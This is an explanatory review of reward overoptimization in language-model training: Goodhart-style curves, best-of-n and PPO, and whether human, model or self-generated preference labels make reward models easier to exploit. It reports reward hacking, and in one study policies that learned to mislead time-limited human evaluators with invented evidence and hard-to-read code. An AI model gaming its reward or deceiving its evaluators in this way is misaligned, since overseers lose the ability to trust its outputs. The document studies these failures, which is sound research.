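# Reward overoptimization with human-labelled, model-labelled and self-labelled reward models

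## What reward overoptimization is and where preference labels come from

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. Recognizing good responses is expensive, so developers train a second model to score responses and then train the first model to get high scores. The responses improve at first, but past some point the scores keep rising while the responses stop improving and often get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

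The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses actions, which here are responses. A reward model scores those responses. It learns from preference labels, which are judgments about which of two responses is better. In early systems, people provided these labels. Now another language model often does, and in some recent work the labels come from the policy's own pretrained base model or from the policy itself. Nobody has settled how the source of the labels affects overoptimization. A reward model built from a policy's own concepts might be easier or harder for that policy to exploit than one built on outside judgment.

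### From comparisons to a score

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date, and the user prefers the second answer. Developers collect these verdicts because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

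To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance each way. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing the average of

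−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response))

over the dataset. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13. Because only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to recentre the scores of different reward models before they compare them.

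Developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a "head" that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons. The preference labels shape the scores, but the features used to compute those scores start out as the ones the model learned in pretraining.

The resulting reward model imitates the labellers fairly well, but with some systematic errors. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model never trained on news summaries, but it agreed with labellers about them 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). It was also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making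 it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An error like this does little harm on ordinary summaries, but it does more when an optimization process searches for responses that score well.

### Two ways to optimize against a score

One way to search is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in most of the early work, proximal policy optimization or PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

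average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the policy before this training, and τ sets the strength of a penalty on moving away from the start. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If training did no more than confine the policy to the responses that had been its best 1%, leaving their relative odds alone, the KL divergence would be −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Researchers use it as a gauge of how much optimization the policy has undergone.

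Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. The policy writes n responses, and the one with the highest score is the output. The KL divergence of this procedure has a short derivation. Give each response its rank under the reward model as a number u between 0 and 1, so that a single random response has u uniformly distributed. The best of n then has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n). Hence

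KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats. According to OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

The derivation assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long free-form responses, where repeats are rare, but it can badly overstate the amount of optimization for short answers.

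### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection pushes up. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the true measure of quality, such as human judgment, a larger reward model, or a known correct answer. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward past the point where gold reward peaks. Reward hacking is broader and covers any rise in proxy reward without a rise in gold reward, whether or not gold reward rose first. A reward model's exploitability, for a given policy and amount of optimization, is the size of the gap that opens between proxy and gold reward.

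The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of what the policy is meant to achieve.

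Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization in a setup where people both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the resulting summaries. They used PPO to train policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the amount of optimization, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked them less and less while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

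*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a check that requires fewer resources. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and tracked them with the other. The two scores eventually diverged, with the training model's score higher. The researchers acknowledged that two reward models fitted to similar data may make the same mistakes, which this method cannot detect.

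### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Tracing a full curve with human judges would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the human judges. Their gold reward was the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO and by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

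Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of responses can yield a worse answer. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 responses under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the best of 30,000 responses to the same prompt was good again. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of responses increases.

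Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. With the starting policy's average set to zero, gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The fitted constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near that point.

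Each peak is found by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. Gold reward is 0.8 both at d = 1, which takes about six samples, and at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. It falls to zero at d = 5. The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, while the reinforcement learning curve takes e ≈ 2.7 times the distance, so its decline is more drawn out.

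Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in gold reward comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Independent noise in the proxy would not be enough to cause the decline. Suppose the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gold reward were normally distributed too. A response whose proxy score is one point higher would then have, on average, a gold score higher by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), or half a point if the variances are equal. Selecting for a higher proxy score would therefore still raise gold reward on average, though by less than the proxy score.

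Several of their findings bear on any later comparison between reward models:

- Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. For reinforcement learning α hardly changed with size, and the improvement came from a smaller β. The peak is very sensitive to this constant: with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7.4 nats to 20.
- More data helped, once there was enough of it. Below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times did nothing for the gold score, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
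- The size of the policy mattered little. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger one started out better and gained less.
- PPO used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL cannot serve to compare amounts of optimization across the two methods. A KL penalty in PPO acted like stopping early: it did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance.

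The result on policy size is the surprising one, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit a weak reward model faster, but it rests on two sizes. A recent experiment supports it in a different setting. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a list of criteria. They then measured what share of the criteria newly credited to a policy were rejected by each of three stronger models. The share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size. GPT-4o-mini was a prompted judge rather than a reward model fitted to comparisons, so the experiment does not replicate the earlier result.

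Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about at most 2M of them. No policy can then gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

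where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical reading is that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that extra comparisons pay off very slowly. With p = 1 and K large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by a little over a third.

Their experiment covered the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold labeller and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a linear fit in log M explained 99.0%. The evidence for the square root is therefore weak for that proxy, but the evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is strong.

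### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Overoptimization still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods on the Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the best summaries came after training on only a quarter of the data.

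Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The hump is therefore well established, but its exact form is less certain. The smallest models overoptimized most here. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that policy size matters little, because in a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model too.

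### Who labelled the data

The standard curves are often read as facts about training on human feedback. The labels behind them came from a model.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | People |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | People | A reward model fitted to the other half of the human data |
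| Gao and colleagues | A 6B reward model | The same 6B model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | People | GPT-4 as judge |
| Aouad and colleagues | A 70B reward model | The same 70B model |

Stiennon and colleagues used people both to label and to judge, but they measured only one task at a few points and fitted no law. Gao and colleagues fitted a law, but their setting differs from human labelling in at least three respects. Their labels contained no noise, whereas Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. The gold model was both the labeller and the final judge, so the setup leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. The policy, the proxies and the gold model also all used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

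Label noise may matter the least of these. Aouad and colleagues repeated their runs with about a third of the labels flipped at random, and the same law fitted only slightly less well. But human errors are not random in this way. A labeller who likes confident prose will favour it consistently, and a reward model can learn that preference.

Models began to replace people as labellers early on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. They found that pretrained language models, given comparisons as multiple-choice questions, were getting close to reward models fitted to human verdicts. Since then the sources have multiplied, and it helps to order them by how close they stand to the policy:

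- People are the most distant source. Their mistakes have causes, such as haste or a taste for length, that need have nothing to do with the policy.
- A different language model comes next, such as the GPT-4 labellers in AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback. Distance varies a good deal here, since two models may share much of their training data, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. Gao's gold model belongs in this group as a near relative of the policy.
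- The policy's own pretrained base is closer still. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), takes its labels from there.
- The policy as it currently stands is the closest. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted the model in training to grade its own responses and trained it on the grades.

### Three changes under one name

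An unsupervised reward model is trained on labels that a pretrained model produced without human or other outside labels. By definition, it differs from other reward models only in where its labels come from. In practice, two other things often differ too, and either could affect overoptimization by itself.

A reward model also depends on the model it is built from. Stiennon and colleagues used human labels, but they started the policy and the reward model from the same kind of network, fine-tuned on the same summaries. Their reward model therefore learned human judgments in terms of features very like the policy's own. A developer could also do the reverse, using the policy's base model to label the data and then training an unrelated model on those labels. Whether a reward model uses "the policy's own concepts" depends on the labeller if the phrase means the policy's judgments about quality,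 and on the reward model's starting point if it means the features in which a network represents text. Many human-labelled reward models already share that starting point with their policies.

Reward models also differ in whether they change during training. Gao's proxies stayed fixed, so every point on a curve refers to the same objective. In Yuan's method, the policy grades its own responses, so the grader changes with each round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) presents a reward model that takes in the policy's hidden states (the internal activations behind its responses) and adapts as they change.

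Renewal can help a great deal on paper. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens if developers split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single run is βd log k. This gain cannot grow forever, and Gao and colleagues expected the law to break down when rounds become very short. The gain also depends on where the new labels come from. Gao and colleagues had fresh human feedback in mind, which adds new information about gold reward in every round. If the policy produces the new labels itself, keeping α and β constant is a much stronger assumption, because an error shared by the policy and its labels can persist through every round of relabelling.

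## Why a policy's own concepts could make a reward model easier or harder to exploit

When a policy labels the data for its own reward model, the labels fit concepts the policy already has, which might make the reward model harder to exploit, but they also contain the policy's mistakes, which might make it easier to exploit. Neither effect may matter much if exploitability depends mainly on the reward model's accuracy, size and data, regardless of who did the labelling. Researchers have stated fairly directly that shared mistakes are a danger, and also that the source of the reward is not the core problem. But the prediction that a policy's own concepts make exploitation harder has to be inferred by combining findings on other topics.

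### The case for harder

Labels that follow a concept the model already has seem to be easier to learn from. Internal Coherence Maximization, the labelling method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. This favours labels that follow one familiar concept over labels with scattered mistakes. To separate this effect from accuracy, the researchers made a second, equally accurate set of labels with random mistakes, and gave Llama models each set as examples in a prompt. The method's own labels always produced substantially better results. The researchers suspect this is because they agree better with the model's understanding of the task.

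A reward model that generalizes better should make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and Gao and colleagues expected these responses to cause most of the decline in gold reward. This suggests that such a model would be harder to exploit, but the comparison with random mistakes didn't test that. It measured how accurately a model labels new examples, with no policy optimizing against that model.

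Human labels also have exploitable faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the score that training increases. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. For question answering, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule imitated the human evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63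 between the evaluators themselves.

Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program. Correctness barely improved with training, but evaluators' approval rose, as did the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
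| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was easier to read, so its mistake was easier to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the training rewards therefore seem responsible for the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning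 itself.

This is good evidence that a policy trained on imitations of human judgment can learn to exploit human weaknesses, but weaker evidence that a policy's own labels would be safer, because none of the policies was trained against a reward model that used model-generated labels. A model labeller might also have accepted the same invented statistics.

The argument that a policy's own concepts make a reward model harder to exploit also assumes that the labels follow the concept the developers had in mind. Internal Coherence Maximization did no better than chance on a dataset its creators built in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. More worryingly, the method might find a different concept and apply it consistently. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised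 Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods for eliciting judgments from Llama 3.1 models without labels, including a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that uses less compute. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. On mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions made the judgments worse.

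### The case for easier

Suppose a model treats a common misquotation as genuine. It will write the misquotation often as a policy and mark it as correct as a labeller, so the reward model learns to reward it. More labels from the same model will not correct this. Human labellers may catch the mistake, because one that the policy makes often is likely to appear in the comparisons.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in general terms in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them, and that a reward based on a model's labels inherits that model's biases. They do not quantify how much worse this is when the policy itself is the labeller.

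Consistent mistakes are also easier for policies to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment that held the rate of wrongly rewarded answers fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The policy suppressed that answer less in training as more prompts shared it, and not at all when every prompt did. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that when a judge wrongly rejects correct answers, the errors that generalize are the ones with a pattern. So the consistency of a policy's own labels is an advantage only where the labels are right, because it also makes any mistakes in them easier to learn.

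It is less clear how much of this is specific to a policy's own labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap beyond chance. It found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, which supports the view that a reward model built on the policy's own concepts is easier to exploit. But it also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as they become more capable, so a labeller from another developer may share many of the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for example, a Gemma policy learned to give answers that fooled a Gemma judge, and those answers also fooled a Qwen judge.

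A shared mistake must also be able to become more common for training to exploit it. If the policy already gives the misquotation every time, the proxy is wrong from the start, but this mistake does not widen the gap between the proxy and the true reward during training. The most dangerous shared mistakes are probably those that the policy makes occasionally and the reward model scores above good answers.

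### The case for no difference

Wang and colleagues also write that "the core instability is not the specific reward source". In their account, every source reduces a complicated idea of quality to a simple score, and optimization exploits what the score leaves out. This implies that changing the labeller will not remove overoptimization, but it leaves open whether the change affects the amount, so shared blind spots could still be a concern.

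The stronger claim is that the labeller makes no difference once reward models match in accuracy, size and data. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduce overoptimization, which is consistent with this claim but does not test it, because they used the same labeller throughout. The claim does hold exactly in a simple mathematical setting.

### A small model of shared error

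Let X be the true quality of a response and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, X with variance 1 and Z with variance 0.5, and that they are independent. The proxy then has variance 1.5 and standard deviation 1.22. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 responses has an average proxy score of

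3.24 × 1.22 ≈ 3.97

By the earlier formula for independent noise, two thirds of this score is quality, so the chosen response has an average quality of about 2.65, and the other 1.32 is error.

Now suppose an evaluator checks the chosen responses, and that the evaluator's own error has variance 0.5 and correlation r with the reward model's error. On average the evaluator reports

2.65 + 1.32r

An evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's (r = 0) gives a score of 2.65, which reveals the whole gap. With r = 0.5 the score is 3.31, which reveals half of it. An evaluator that shares the whole error gives 3.97, which reveals none of it. The responses are equally good in all three cases. An experiment whose gold standard is closely related to the reward model can therefore find little overoptimization simply because the two make the same mistakes. Human evaluators can share a reward's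 errors too. Those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had weaknesses in common with the training rewards, and only the known correct answers exposed the problem.

The case for no difference follows from the correlation between proxy and quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives it as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. Here it is 1/√1.5, or 0.82. Multiplying by 3.24 gives the quality of the best of 1,000 responses, 2.65 again. The same correlation determines how often the reward model ranks a random pair correctly:

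accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π ≈ 80%

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives such a link between accuracy and lost quality, also assuming normal distributions and independent noise. Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy lead to responses of the same quality, regardless of who labelled the data.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reward model might exaggerate the merits of good responses, or it might overrate poor ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with a covariance c between quality and error. If a is the variance of quality and b the variance of the error, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

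(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of quality. Keeping a = 1 and b = 0.5 and again choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives the following results, with the gap calculated before rounding.

| Correlation of quality and error | Proxy score | True quality | Gap | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.82 | 2.95 | 1.86 | 86% |
| 0 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 2.89 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 76% |
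| −0.71 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 | 75% |

The gap is largest for the best responses and disappears for the worst. When the gap correlates positively with response quality, the reward model mostly exaggerates real differences in quality, which inflates its scores but does little harm to its ranking. When the correlation is negative, the reward model underrates good responses and overrates poor ones, so it chooses worse responses even though its scores look modest. A comparison of two reward models therefore has to put their scores on a common scale or report gold reward alongside the gap.

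### What it takes for quality to fall

Every row of the table shows a shortfall in quality rather than a decline. For normal variables, average quality is a straight-line function of the proxy score, and the line slopes downward only if c is below −a. A covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in magnitude, so this can happen only if the error varies more than quality does. In the example, c cannot go below −0.71, but a downward slope would need it to be below −1. Even if larger errors allowed a downward slope, quality would fall from the start because the line is straight. It could not rise and then fall, which is the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed and that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as common when an algorithm optimizes a proxy.

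A rise followed by a fall requires the highest-scoring responses to be different from the rest. Go back to independent errors, and suppose that one response in 10,000 is an exploit, with an average quality of 0 and a proxy score of 8. An ordinary response almost never scores that high, so an exploit wins whenever the sample contains one. The average quality of the chosen response is then

- 2.03 for the best of 100
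- 2.39 for the best of 1,000
- 1.16 for the best of 10,000
- about 0 for the best of 100,000

The exploits lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal them.

Researchers have proved more general versions of this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are much less rare. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has light tails but no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward even though they stay close to the starting policy and are no better than it. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to go with poor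 quality, and optimization drives quality to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues also found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation for those models. It does not rule out rare exploits, because one of their samples contained 16,000 responses and would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring result for light tails may not apply.

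### The same error under two policies

Suppose a second policy produces the exploit once in a million responses instead of once in 10,000, and is otherwise identical. The reward model is the same and its accuracy is practically unchanged, but the response it scores highest out of 10,000 now has an average quality of 3.11 instead of 1.16. Using the policy's own concepts could therefore make a reward model easier to exploit if they lead it to overrate things the policy readily writes, or harder to exploit if they mainly remove odd mistakes that the policy would otherwise have stumbled on. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not distinguish these cases.

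Reinforcement learning depends on the policy in a similar way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. If the responses share no features, training pushes each one up or down at a rate of

probability of the response × (its proxy reward − the policy's average proxy reward)

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 10%, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.8. Training pushes the policy toward each of these two responses in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best response and 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, about nine times as much. The policy can therefore get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time. If the reward model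 wrongly gave that response −1, the policy would not get stuck on it, and Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial.

They also identify errors that are usually benign. A wrong score below the policy's average generally does not make a response more likely, and a wrong score for a very improbable response has little effect. The guarantee for improbable responses requires a rarity that grows exponentially with training time. This matches the example with exploits, which do little damage in a sample of 100 but ruin a sample of 100,000. The harmful errors are high scores for poor responses and middling scores for poor responses that the policy writes more often than good ones.

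Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust the usual accuracy measure to ignore some of the harmless errors. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, which counts slightly against the theory. The low correlations are a bigger problem for the argument that the labeller makes no difference, because accuracy leaves much of the gain unexplained and the labeller could explain part of it.

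It also matters which responses are used to measure a reward model's accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training pairs that came from that policy. Raising the share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on the policy's own responses from 59% to 66% but lowered accuracy on responses from a standard dataset from 76% to 63%. Reward models that did well on the standard dataset but badly on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. The same larger reward model produced all the labels, so the difference came from the source of the responses. A fair test of a policy's own labels would therefore have to compare them with other labels for the same responses.

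Razin and colleagues mainly studied how fast a policy learns. They proved that learning is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Because different policies write different responses, a reward model can work well for one policy but poorly for another. In their experiments with public reward models, the one that led to the most gold reward varied from policy to policy. A reward model built from a policy's own concepts might score that policy's typical responses especially far apart and so train it faster, but this would not make the reward model harder to exploit. One of the public reward models spread its scores most widely for every policy they tried and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the extra proxy reward did not turn into higher gold reward.

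## Human labels against GPT-4 labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of human and model labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They built a simulator that replaces human labellers with prompted language models, so that researchers can test training methods at about a fiftieth of the cost. To check the simulator, they trained the same policy on human labels and on two kinds of simulated labels. Training on human labels led to overoptimization, but training on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt did not, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

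GPT-4 also judged the policies trained on its own labels, and those labels were much more consistent than the human ones. Either fact could explain the difference in results, so the comparison doesn't show that a reward model is harder to exploit when a model labels its data. It is also only indirect evidence about a policy's own concepts, because GPT-4 was a different and much stronger model than the policy.

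### One policy and three sources of labels

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. It wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and the labels came from three sources:

- People. The researchers tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time.
- A noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators. These were different prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older text-davinci-003. The researchers also flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random.
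- GPT-4 with one prompt. The researchers set its sampling temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts nearly repeatable.

Every reward model started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA network as the policy, so the three arms differed in the source of their labels but not in the reward models' initial features.

The researchers optimized against each reward model with PPO, best-of-n, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. They measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which a judge preferred the policy's response to one from text-davinci-003. In each arm, the same source provided the labels and judged the responses.

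| Source of labels | How often one label differed from the majority of three others | Judge | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | People | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | The same annotators, without flips | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 10% | GPT-4 | No |

With human labels, people scored only two best-of-n results. The best of 16 responses had a win rate of 51% and the best of 1,024 had 50.7%, with a standard error of nearly two points, so the decline was small, if there was one at all. PPO reached its highest win rates after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. With GPT-4 labels, best-of-n kept improving as n grew, and the best of 1,024 looked much better than PPO. When people judged the policies based on human labels, they preferred PPO, which had a win rate of 55%.

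Best-of-n was the only method that applied the same amount of optimization in every arm, about 5.9 nats at n = 1,024. For PPO, the researchers used a KL penalty ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones. They also plotted win rates against each reward model's own score, and those scores have different scales. Win rates may also peak with reward models trained on GPT-4 labels, but beyond the range of the experiment.

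### GPT-4 as both labeller and judge

Because GPT-4 as judge shares the errors of GPT-4 as labeller, it can detect only the places where the reward model imitated it badly. Using the same kind of labeller and judge can still reveal overoptimization, as it did when people filled both roles in AlpacaFarm's human arm and in the earlier experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. The GPT-4 result therefore shows only that, within the range tested, the reward model copied GPT-4 well enough that optimization did not expose serious flaws in the copy. It does not show whether people would have liked the responses less.

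Dubois and colleagues compared the majority vote of four GPT-4 labels with the majority vote of four human labels, and the two differed on 33% of pairs. A majority vote removes much of the random variation, so a good part of this disagreement is probably systematic, although a vote of four people is still noisy.

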